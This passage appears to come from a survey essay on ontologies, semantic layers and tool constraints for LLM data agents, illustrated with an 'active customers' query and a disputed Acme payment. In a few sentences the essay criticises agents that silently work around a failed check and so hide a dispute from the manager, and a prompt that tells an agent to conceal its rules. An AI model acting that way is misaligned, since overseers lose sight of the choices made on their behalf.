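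The layer rules out 19,000, which is wrong on any reading because it counts orders rather than customers, and it returns 7,900 every time. But 7,900 answers the question only because somebody, perhaps in the finance department, defined an active customer as one who has ordered recently. A support manager may use the same words to ask how many people could call the help line, and would want the number of open accounts. The manager will also get 7,900, and may be less likely to doubt it because the definition is official.

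### The insurance benchmark of 2023

In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, which later papers still cite, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about 13 tables from a standard data model for property insurance. The questions ranged from simple lists of claims to calculations such as the total loss on each policy. GPT-4 received each question with either the database schema or an ontology of the same business. It wrote SQL when given the schema and SPARQL, a query language for knowledge graphs, when given the ontology. Software then translated the SPARQL into SQL using the researchers' mappings.

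| Questions | Schema only | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculations, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, five or more tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculations, five or more tables | 0% | 38.5% |

The researchers repeated the questions over about three weeks. GPT-4 never correctly answered 27 of the 43 questions when it worked from the schema, and never correctly answered 5 when it used the knowledge graph.

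The kinds of error also differed. When GPT-4 worked from the schema, it made up columns, values and joins. With the ontology, it invented no terms, but it sometimes took a wrong path between two terms or reversed a relation. In both cases, some queries returned an internal identifier when the question asked for claims by claim number.

All three researchers worked at data.world, which sells knowledge-graph software. They published the data and questions so others could repeat the test. They concede that one could call the result predictable, since the knowledge graph contained all the context the questions needed.

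### Checking queries against the ontology

*Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) used the same benchmark to test whether the ontology could also catch bad queries. In the paper's example, the ontology states that the relation "sold by agent" runs from a policy to an agent, but GPT-4 writes a query in which it runs from an agent to a policy. An ordinary program compares the query with the ontology and writes an explanation of the conflict. GPT-4 then rewrites the query. If the third rewrite fails, the system answers "unknown".

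With this check, 72.55 percent of answers were right, 8 percent were "unknown" and 19.44 percent were wrong. The share of right answers was about 18 points higher than the 54.2 percent that the earlier system reached without any check. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, partly because some became "unknown", which is much safer for the user. The paper reports a gain of almost 30 points over the first attempt, but it counted a first attempt as right only if it also passed the check.

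During a repair, GPT-4 received the faulty query and the explanation, but not the user's question. The repaired query could therefore fit the ontology but answer a different question. The check later became part of a data.world product.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested the check's eight rules on answers from seven newer models about UniProt, a public database of proteins. The rules flagged 87.8 percent of the wrong answers, but also 90.2 percent of the correct ones. Two of the rules reject answers that contain internal identifiers. Answers in this test often had to contain them, so these two rules probably caused many of the false alarms. The other six rules flagged 34.8 percent of wrong answers and 22.1 percent of correct ones.

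The researchers also built their own checks from UniProt's official ontology, but these flagged correct answers (16.8 percent) almost as often as wrong ones (18.9 percent). Many false alarms arose because the ontology lacked a term that appeared in the data. The checks caught none of the 245 artificial faults that changed a query's meaning but kept its form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. At the retailer, such a check would accept the queries that produced 7,400, 7,900 and 12,000, because all three combine customers, orders and dates in permitted ways.

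### A smaller advantage with newer models

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Ganz and Perigaud work at dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer.

| | GPT-4, 2023 | Newer models, original tables | Newer models, with three added tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL from the schema | 32.7% | 64.5% | 84.1–90.0% |
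| Semantic layer | 60.5% | 72.7% | 98.2–100% |

On the original tables, the layer's advantage fell from 28 points to 8. Three of the 11 questions needed joins that the layer could not express, so it failed on those every time and was right on the other eight. Adding three tables that combined some of the original ones solved this problem, but it also helped the agents that wrote their own SQL. Sonnet's accuracy when writing SQL from the schema rose by 25.5 points, and switching to the layer then added only 8.2 more.

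Ganz and Perigaud argue that the type of failure matters more than the rate. When the layer could not answer, the user saw an error message, while a bad SQL query returned a plausible wrong number. A bound agent has the same advantage when it stops because it finds no suitable term. Their further claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data holds for joins and arithmetic. But if the model picks the wrong measure, or the measure's definition isn't the one the user had in mind, the software will calculate the wrong quantity without showing an error.

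*How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026), a post from another vendor, Bodo, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same questions without a hand-modelled layer. The eleven public questions are now too few and too easy to show which approach is better.

Ontologies sometimes gave strong models no advantage. On UniProt, Orzechowski and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6 percent of questions correctly without an ontology and 95.2 percent with the official one in its prompt. The weaker Gemma-4-31B improved from 15.7 to 44.4 percent with the ontology. This is partly because these agents could explore the database before answering, which GPT-4 could not do in 2023. Some models may also have memorized UniProt during training. When the researchers replaced the names in Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, with meaningless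 codes, Sonnet's accuracy without an ontology fell from 96.0 to 68.3 percent. But memorization can't fully explain the results, because Sonnet answered every question about a large private database correctly.

More importantly, the researchers had screened out ambiguous questions. If another plausible reading would change the answer, the question had to specify the intended reading. The questions therefore left no ambiguous terms, such as "active", for the ontology to clarify, and the result mainly shows that strong models can navigate a database without an ontology.

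Clear table names may be enough for some databases. In *The 7-Table Fallacy*, axiussdc describes a test by Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck, in which leading models given only the schema scored 94 to 95 percent on BIRD, a common SQL benchmark. axiussdc doubts that models would do as well on large companies' databases. On Spider2-snow, a harder benchmark, *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15 percent with a semantic layer, compared with 31.26 percent for the best schema-based method it lists. But the methods used different models, and the paper notes that the layer contained knowledge about each database that the other systems did not have.

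### More information or more structure?

The main difficulty with nearly all these comparisons is that an ontology gives the model information the schema lacks and also puts that information in a formal structure. Sequeda and colleagues never gave GPT-4 the schema together with the ontology's definitions in ordinary English, so their 37.5-point gain could come from the added information or the formal structure.

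Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retailer's data, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document in ordinary prose, about 9,000 characters long. The document explained, for instance, that "sales" means online sales unless the question says otherwise, and that "last quarter" counts back from the last date in the data. The models' accuracy was between 45.5 and 50.5 percent with only the schema, and about 68 percent for all three with the document. One common mistake without the document was to add up daily stock counts, which gave a total about 1,000 times too high.

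No software enforced the definitions in this test, so the improvement of 17 to 23 points came from the information in them alone. The researchers work at Cube, which sells a formal semantic layer, but they did not test one here. They also cite a study at Bayer in which giving GPT-4 a document about the business raised its accuracy on 60 drug-safety questions from 8.3 to 78.3 percent.

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, comes closer to separating the two effects. The test used DABStep, a benchmark about card payments whose hard questions mostly concern fees. Each model worked under four conditions:

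- with the schema only
- with an empty structure, which had lookup tools and named measures but no definitions or formulas
- with the benchmark's 22,000-character manual pasted into the prompt
- with a full structured file that Ye had written from the manual, so that the lookup tools returned definitions and formulas.

| Accuracy on hard questions | Schema | Empty structure | Pasted manual | Full structure |
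|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

The empty structure added 0 to 15 points, and filling in the definitions added another 26 to 36, so the information mattered more than the structure. But the full structure also outperformed the pasted manual by 14 to 45 points, even though both contained the fee rules.

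One question was about the average fee on a €50 credit transaction. Both the manual and the structured file explain that a blank in the fee table means a rule applies to every type of transaction. The agent with the structured file looked this up, included the rows with blanks and got the correct fee of 0.352294, while the agent with the manual left those rows out and got 0.353053. Ye suggests that a rule is easier to apply when the agent looks it up than when it is in the middle of a long prompt.

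This does not prove that the definitions have to be formal, since a lookup tool could also return paragraphs of the manual. The structured file also contained more information than the manual. It had formulas in SQL, and Ye had settled three points that the manual leaves open. For example, the data sometimes use an empty list to mean "applies to everything", which the manual never mentions. Reversing that interpretation changes the answer to 87 of 97 payment questions. Ye acknowledges that separating the effect of these additions would require another test condition without them.

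In a MotherDuck comparison that Ye cites, ordinary text with SQL scored 100 percent and an automatically generated semantic layer scored 95 percent. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) kept the model, prompt and questions the same and changed only how it represented an ontology. Accuracy ranged from 10 to 100 percent, and departing from expressive names was one of the changes that lowered it. Much of an ontology's value to a language model seems to come from words that would also help a person.

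The formal part helps more clearly when software can execute it. Ye turned the file's formulas into ready-made database views, which gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. Agents that had to write their own queries from the same definitions got 60.8 percent of these questions right with GLM and 94.9 percent with GPT-5.6. Executable definitions therefore prevented errors with both models, but far fewer with GPT-5.6, the strongest model. The views covered only about half of the hard questions.

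### Choices that the definitions leave open

Even a good semantic layer settles only the choices its designers anticipated. If the retailer's manager asks for the ten best customers and two customers tie for tenth place, a definition of "active" doesn't settle whom to include. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) studied such choices in four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*.

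One of their requests was for the average rental price per day of a set of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is ($3 + $1) ÷ 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $6 ÷ 4 = $1.50. Both readings are reasonable, and the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

The researchers built 204 tests, each with one open request that could be read in two ways and two specific requests that each spelled out one reading. The models answered 80 to 98 percent of the specific requests correctly. But when a model could calculate both readings, it gave both in response to the open request in only 15 to 58 percent of tests. Models mentioned that there was a choice in 38 to 70 percent of all tests. The prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, so models may mention the choice even less often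 in ordinary use.

Most SQL benchmarks, like the tagging tests, accept only one answer per question, so their accuracy figures can count valid answers as wrong. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, accepting both raised the models' accuracy from 25 to 57 percent. An agent will score well on such questions if its ontology's author shares the question writer's assumptions, even if a real user would have meant something else.

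A second model may not catch a misreading. *ABISS* (2026), which tests database agents in conversations with a simulated user, found that models that don't ask about an ambiguous question tend to share a default reading of it, and that models ask less often when this default is strong. Several agents could all take "active customers" to mean accounts marked "active" and misread the support manager's or the finance department's request.

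### Asking the person instead

A clarifying question can reveal a meaning that nobody has written down. The retailer's agent could ask, "Do you mean customers who ordered something, or everyone with an open account?" According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst already rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if the people who set it up have told it to.

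Agents have difficulty knowing when to ask for clarification. In one part of ABISS, they had to reply immediately with either a query or a comment on the question. The four large systems commented on 58 to 60 percent of the ambiguous questions, and the other five on 30 to 32 percent. Asking can also make models more likely to write a query for a question the data cannot answer. When the simulated user refused to clarify such questions, models that had asked still ended with a query in 51 percent of conversations, compared with 24 percent when they had to reply immediately to the same questions.

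Xu and colleagues propose calculating an answer for every likely reading of a request and showing the answers together. The retailer's agent would report that 7,400 customers ordered between July and September and that 12,000 accounts are open today. In their tests, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than first asking which reading the user meant. However, the tests used a simulated user that always recognized the intended reading, while a busy manager may copy the first number.

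Showing every result also becomes awkward when a request contains several ambiguous terms. Three meanings of "active" and two of "last quarter" give six numbers, and asking the user which meaning of "active" they intend would reduce them to two. Xu and colleagues tested only one ambiguity at a time. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a test with several ambiguities per request, in which the agent can explore the data and ask more than once.

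A semantic layer can reduce the need for clarifying questions, because the agent can show the layer's definition beside its answer. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who ask about active customers mean what the layer's definition says. If the agent always uses that definition silently, 30 people get the wrong number. If it asks everyone what they mean, 70 people answer a question they didn't need. If it shows the definition beside the number, and half of the other 30 notice the mismatch and correct it, 15 people are left with the wrong number and nobody answers a needless question. That may be good enough for a routine report, but the agent should probably ask before it emails every "active" customer.

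The agent also has to use the reply correctly. Many systems combine the original request and the user's choice into a new question, but the new question can omit a formula or a column that the user asked for. Xu and colleagues found that keeping the original request and adding the choice as one clause gave the right result 80.7 percent of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than rewriting the request. At the retailer, the agent would keep the manager's sentence and add "count everyone who had an open account on 30 September". It would then find that the status column has no history and have to tell the manager that the database can't answer the question.

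## Agents whose actions are defined by an ontology

A mistaken payment is harder to undo than a wrong answer, so some designers use an ontology to define what an agent can do, as well as the terms it uses to read data.

### Messages that named their ontology

Researchers tried something similar in the 1990s, long before language models. They designed two languages for messages between software agents: the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), and later FIPA-ACL, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Messages in both languages had a field for naming an ontology. An invented FIPA-ACL message might contain:

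| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of act | request |
| Sender | purchasing agent |
| Receiver | payments agent |
| Content | pay Acme 20,000 dollars |
| Ontology | supplier-payments |

A message's ontology field identifies what gives "a meaning to the symbols" in its content, according to *Agent Communication*, a university page listing the fields. The field is useful only if both agents have the ontology, and FIPA assumed that any two agents that wanted to communicate would already share one. Software could then check a message against the ontology. In an example from the documentation for JADE, a platform for building such agents, the receiver checks that a person's age is an integer. This check would reject "blue" as an age but wouldn't detect an age that is ten years too high.

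*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) reports that FIPA-ACL stayed mostly in academic and defense projects because its ontologies were hard to manage and its XML messages were long. *Augmenting Agent Platforms to Facilitate Conversation Reasoning* (2015) describes both languages as widely adopted, but its evidence is that agent-building toolkits often supported them. Both accounts can be true if researchers had the tools and few businesses used them.

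KQML's "tell" and FIPA-ACL's "inform" both let one agent make another aware of a fact, but their formal definitions differ, which makes the two languages incompatible (*Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, 2017). In a work plan for FIPA, Charlton and Greenwood noted that standards rarely supported messages that drew on several ontologies, so agents could interpret the links between terms differently within one conversation.

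Messages in both languages were written in formal terms, not in a manager's own words. Somebody had therefore decided what "pay" should mean and how much to pay before an agent sent the message. In present systems, a language model makes those decisions each time it turns a sentence into an action.

### Four payments that pass every check

A current agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs. An ontology can restrict those calls as follows.

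1. The designer turns classes and relations into tools. A class "payment", with relations to a supplier, invoices and credit notes, becomes a tool that takes those three things as inputs.
2. Each input gets a type. The supplier has to be in the company's records, and the invoices have to be unpaid invoices from that supplier.
3. Constraints become checks. Before the call, software might check that the total is positive and the invoices are due this month. Afterwards, it might check that the company's balance with the supplier fell by the amount paid.
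4. If a check fails before the payment, the software refuses the call and sends the model an explanation, and the model can try again.

Constraints can also come from sources other than an ontology. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, by Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, describes a system that converts a company's policy documents into code that checks each action before the agent takes it.

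Suppose a manager writes, "Pay what we owe Acme this month." Acme's invoices due this month total $40,000, but the manager's company disputes $15,000 of them. Acme has also issued a $5,000 credit note, which reduces what the company owes. The agent could reasonably pay $40,000, $35,000, $25,000 or $20,000, depending on whether it withholds the disputed amount and whether it applies the credit.

| Payment | What the agent includes | Types and basic checks | Rule: no disputed invoices | Rule: use credit notes |
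|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | All invoices | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| $35,000 | All invoices, less the credit note | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| $25,000 | Undisputed invoices | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $20,000 | Undisputed invoices, less the credit note | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each of the four possible payments goes to a real supplier, has a positive total and covers only unpaid invoices due this month, so the types and basic checks accept all four. Adding either rule alone leaves two possible payments, and adding both leaves one.

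The rules also depend on how the designer built the tool. If the tool took a single amount instead of lists of invoices and credit notes, a rule about credit notes could only cap the payment at $35,000, and a $25,000 payment that ignored the credit would pass.

A programmer can't derive either rule from the meaning of "invoice" or "payment". Someone in finance has to decide whether the company withholds disputed amounts, and the contract with Acme may limit that choice. Someone also has to decide how to treat the credit note. If Acme issued it to settle part of the dispute, it reduces the disputed amount from $15,000 to $10,000, and the right payment is $25,000. To handle this case, the ontology needs a relation between each credit note and the invoice it corrects, and someone has to record it whenever a note arrives.

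With both rules in place, the agent pays $20,000 every time, which will sometimes be wrong. For example, the manager may have settled the dispute by telephone an hour ago and now want to pay the full $40,000. If the agent tries to pay $40,000 and the software rejects the payment, the manager may find out that the records are out of date. But if the tool calculates the amount, it will pay $20,000 without any warning.

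Sending a failed check back to the model can also hide a choice from the manager. Suppose the company has only the rule against disputed invoices and the agent tries to pay $40,000. The failed check shows that some invoices are in dispute, so the agent removes them and pays $25,000. That call passes the check, and the manager never hears about the dispute or the unused credit. Sending the explanation of such a failure to the manager would be safer.

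### Compiling an ontology into tools

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) had language models write tools and checks, because writing them by hand takes a lot of work. Their agent read 30 chemistry papers on making metal–organic polyhedra (cage-like molecules) and recorded the contents in a knowledge graph.

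1. A language model read the ontology and wrote Python functions for creating each kind of record. Formal axioms, such as which classes a relation may connect, became checks in the code. Comments in ordinary language became guidance for the agent.
2. Another agent packaged these functions as tools.
3. The agent that read the papers called the tools to record each fact. It had no other way to write to the graph.
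4. When a call broke a rule, the tool returned an explanation, and the agent tried again.
5. Software matched the names of chemicals to entries that the existing graph already contained.

If the ontology's author wrote "excludes disputed invoices" as a comment, the model handling the payment to Acme would receive it as advice, and no check would enforce it. The accounting taxonomy has the same weakness, since it excludes leases from long-term debt only in prose.

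In one example from the paper, the agent reads that chemists heated a mixture "at 120 C". It enters the unit as "C", but the tool rejects this and lists two permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent correctly chooses "degree Celsius". The unit check would also have accepted "kelvin", and the record would then have given the temperature as 120 kelvin, or about −153 degrees Celsius.

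Annotators had recorded 6,705 items from the papers by hand. The agent found 81 percent of them, and 84 percent of what it recorded matched the annotators' records. Zhou and colleagues give no scores for competing systems, but they tested their own system with parts removed. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Type of information | Full system | Without checks and feedback | Without outside databases |
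|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in making the molecule | 0.843 | 0.572 | 0.800 |
| Measurements of the product | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.610 |
| Building units of the molecule | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0 |
| Chemicals used | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.732 |

Checks and feedback helped a lot with the steps but hardly at all with anything else. Steps have an order and many required fields, and without feedback the agent more often misnumbered them, split them up or filled fields with placeholders. An item counted only if a fixed query could retrieve it from the graph, so a step that the agent understood but recorded incompletely was scored as missing. Part of the improvement therefore comes from more complete records and may not reflect better reading.

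Valid records were often wrong. Of the 6,414 items the agent put in the graph, 999 (15.6 percent) did not match the annotators' records, although every item had gone in through the tools. Some of these mismatches may be differences in wording, since the scoring required nearly exact matches. The study measured fidelity to what the chemists wrote rather than only counting rule violations. But the agent had the same task for every paper, so the results don't show how well it would follow a user's instruction.

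### An ontology that a model builds for the task

OaK, a system from Zhang and colleagues, gives an agent a schema and a set of permitted functions. It also uses language models to create the ontology.

1. A model reads a description of the task and a sample of training examples, lists what the task requires and drafts a schema.
2. A logical reasoner looks for contradictions. For instance, the schema must not imply that a restaurant is a kind of city.
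3. A model extracts data into a knowledge graph that follows the schema.
4. A model combines nine general operations, such as looking up, filtering and adding, into functions for the task.
5. An agent attempts the training examples with these functions. A second model, acting as a judge, reviews the failures and proposes changes to the schema and functions.
6. After at most five rounds, the system freezes both and moves on to new requests.

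Zhang and colleagues used three existing tests. In TravelPlanner, the agent plans multi-day trips. In CRMArenaPro, it works with a company's customer records, and in ToolQA, it answers questions about collections of data. They compared OaK with a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and with four agents that have more elaborate designs.

| Test and model | Plain agent | Best other method | OaK |
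|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| TravelPlanner, GPT-4o-mini | 4.5% | 16.3% | 19.7% |
| CRMArenaPro, business customers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| CRMArenaPro, business customers, GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 49.2% | 63.9% |
| ToolQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| ToolQA, GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 50.5% | 59.3% |

OaK came first on every test, though its lead on TravelPlanner was small. On that test it used less input text than the plain agent but took longer than several other methods, mainly because it built a new graph for every request.

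The functions seem to matter most. Removing them cut GPT-4o-mini's pass rate on TravelPlanner from 19.7 to 9.9 percent, even though the agent still had the schema and the graph. The researchers did not test the functions without the schema. The functions also contain knowledge about how to do the task, so the gain could come more from that knowledge than from formal structure, as in many comparisons of database agents.

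These are mostly task scores, but one TravelPlanner measure comes closer to testing whether the agent did what the user meant. It counts the plans that meet every explicit requirement in a request, such as a budget. With DeepSeek, 61.6 percent of OaK's plans did so, compared with 36.4 percent for the plain agent and 59.5 percent for the best other method. Even though OaK's agent could use only permitted terms and functions, more than a third of its plans broke at least one stated requirement. The test covers only requirements that the user stated, so it can't measure misreadings of a phrase like "what we owe".

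Such a misreading could happen before any function runs. One of OaK's general operations uses a language model to sort a request into typed fields, keeping only what the user said or strongly implied. For the Acme instruction, it might fill in "supplier: Acme" and "period: this month". If the schema has no field for disputed invoices, nothing at this stage would prompt the agent to ask about them.

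### Financial rules as advice

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) applied formal rules to questions about the filings of four companies, including Boeing and American Express. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, received three relevant passages and had a calculator, a Python interpreter and web search. It also received a selection from more than 80 rules on accounting, SEC requirements and arithmetic. A language model had translated the rules from ordinary English into SMT-LIB, a notation that automatic theorem provers can read.

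VERAFI, however, put the rules in the prompt and asked the agent to verify its own calculations, rather than using a prover to check the answers. Although the rules are written as constraints, the agent can ignore them, unlike a check that blocks a call.

| System | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| Model with retrieved passages | 52.4% |
| Agent with tools and web search | 90.4% |
| Agent with tools, web search and rules | 94.7% |

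Most of the improvement came from the tools and web search. The rules added 4.3 points, which may be less than one question is worth. The test seems to have had about 21 questions, because the share of questions for which each search method in the paper found a relevant passage is a multiple of 1/21. The prompt with rules also differed in other ways, such as asking for a more concise answer. Another language model judged the answers. Both researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which sells the software that produced the rules and ran the judging.

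The score measured whether answers were correct, but didn't distinguish misread questions from bad arithmetic or invented figures. Some rules can also be misread. One defines the ratio of debt to equity as total debt divided by shareholders' equity, but doesn't define total debt. The invented company has $950 million in bonds and bank loans and another $150 million in leases. If it had $500 million in equity, its ratio would be 1.9 without leases and 2.2 with them, and both answers would satisfy the rule.

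*Instruction Following for Finance* tests instructions more directly. It gave 53 models 88 prompts based on financial analysts' work, with requirements that software can verify, and even the best models failed some of them. But it does not compare agents with and without an ontology, and software can verify only the requirements that a prompt states explicitly. Xu and colleagues' ambiguous database requests are closer to the Acme problem because each had two known readings, although they were questions rather than instructions to act.

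A direct test could combine these approaches. Before the agent sees the instruction, researchers would write down what the manager wants, for example a payment of $25,000 because the credit note belongs to the dispute. They would run the same agent with ordinary tools and with tools built from an ontology, giving it the same background information both times. Then they would count the payments that passed every check but were not what the manager wanted.

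### Instructions that the ontology does not cover

Suppose the manager writes, "Ask Acme for another 30 days," and the ontology has actions for paying, scheduling and cancelling payments but none for negotiating. The agent could schedule the payment for 30 days later. The supplier, amount and date would be valid, but Acme would not have agreed to wait, and the company might owe a late fee. As with a missing accounting concept, using the nearest permitted term can be worse than using none.

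The designer can prevent this by including an action that refers the request to a person. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) adds a queue for decisions that a human must make. In one example, from medical billing in Arizona, the rules require a person to decide how to respond to a patient's relapse. The designer could also learn from frequent referrals which actions are missing.

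Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, describe a platform in which agents can change a company's records only through methods that the ontology declares. They recommend it for fields with explicit rules and slowly changing concepts, such as finance, but not for fields where new kinds of things keep appearing. They say that systems for a private clinic and for car loans have confirmed that the platform is practical, but they give no measurements. Even a fairly stable field seems to produce cases that its standard concepts don't cover, since US companies still create about a sixth of their accounting tags themselves.

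Mantsivoda and Gavrilina acknowledge that building the ontology takes significant expertise, though they expect most of the work to come at the start. That may be optimistic for payments. If Acme starts offering an early-payment discount, somebody has to add it to the ontology, decide how it interacts with disputes and credit notes, and update the tools. Zhou and colleagues' method could generate the new tools automatically, but they have not yet tested what happens when the ontology changes.

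Sterling has a human expert write the ontology. A language model then works out which agents the system needs and which rules it must enforce. To check the result, the expert can follow a case from start to finish and look for steps that should be impossible but that no rule prevents. Someone who followed Acme's invoices this way would probably notice that the agent could pay a disputed one.

Models can also propose new terms while a system is under development. In an early round of the travel task, OaK's judge found that the schema listed hotels' prices but not their minimum stay or maximum number of guests. The agent was choosing cheap hotels that wouldn't accept the booking. The judge added both fields, but the function that selected hotels didn't use them, so plans kept failing until the judge changed that function too.

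OaK's judge could find this gap because the test scored every plan. Nobody scores ordinary payments, so a $40,000 payment looks successful unless someone remembers the dispute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reliable way to evaluate the task.

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang et al., 2026) surveys systems in which agents propose changes to an ontology. It recommends that automatic validation and human reviewers decide which changes to accept, and that designers keep old versions so they can undo a change. Validation alone would not be enough for Acme. An agent could propose defining "amount owed" as the total of unpaid invoices. A logical reasoner would find no contradiction in this definition, or in one that leaves out disputed invoices, so a human reviewer would have to notice the difference.

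Letting an agent add actions to an ontology is riskier than letting it add descriptive terms. If an agent adds a term for "invoices awaiting a credit note", the worst result is probably a confusing report or a wrong total. If it adds an action that marks a dispute as settled, it can get around the rule against paying disputed invoices. Designers could let agents create some descriptive terms provisionally but require a person to approve every new action.

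### Finding a wrong reading afterwards

Designers can reply that an ontology is useful even if it fails to prevent some misreadings, because it leaves a record that people can check. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an ontology can make goals and constraints explicit enough to verify, though it cannot decide which values a system should adopt.

In Sterling's design, agents can only propose actions. A central program with information about the whole system checks each proposal against the rules and records every decision in a log that nobody can edit. If it rejects a proposal, it records which rule the action would have broken. The program can also catch conflicts that individual agents can't detect. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but the total is not, so the central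 program will not approve both. A similar rule could stop two agents from each paying Acme's $20,000.

Sterling proves that such a system never breaks its rules on its own, even if the agents propose something absurd. A human with authority can still override the rules. The proof does not cover whether the rules are right, and Sterling states that the system will enforce a badly specified rule and so behave wrongly in practice. A log of the $40,000 payment would show a valid supplier, valid invoices and an approval.

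Still, a log written in explicit terms makes it much easier to find related mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 500 payments in a month and wrongly includes disputed invoices in 20 of them. An auditor who examines 50 payments at random has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the log records which invoices each payment covered and whether they were in dispute at the time, the auditor can then find the rest with a single search. If it records only amounts, the auditor may have to investigate the other 450 payments one by one.

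This works only if the agent records the terms it used and people can see them. VERAFI's prompt tells the agent not to mention the rules or the details of its checks, so that the answer reads like a professional report. A reader who receives a debt ratio of 1.9 may then be unable to tell which definition the agent used.

An audit also comes too late to stop a payment. The agent could show the manager the same information before paying: "Pay Acme $20,000. This covers $25,000 of undisputed invoices, less a $5,000 credit note. I have held back $15,000 that is in dispute." A manager who knows that the credit note belongs to the dispute can correct the amount without knowing anything about the ontology.
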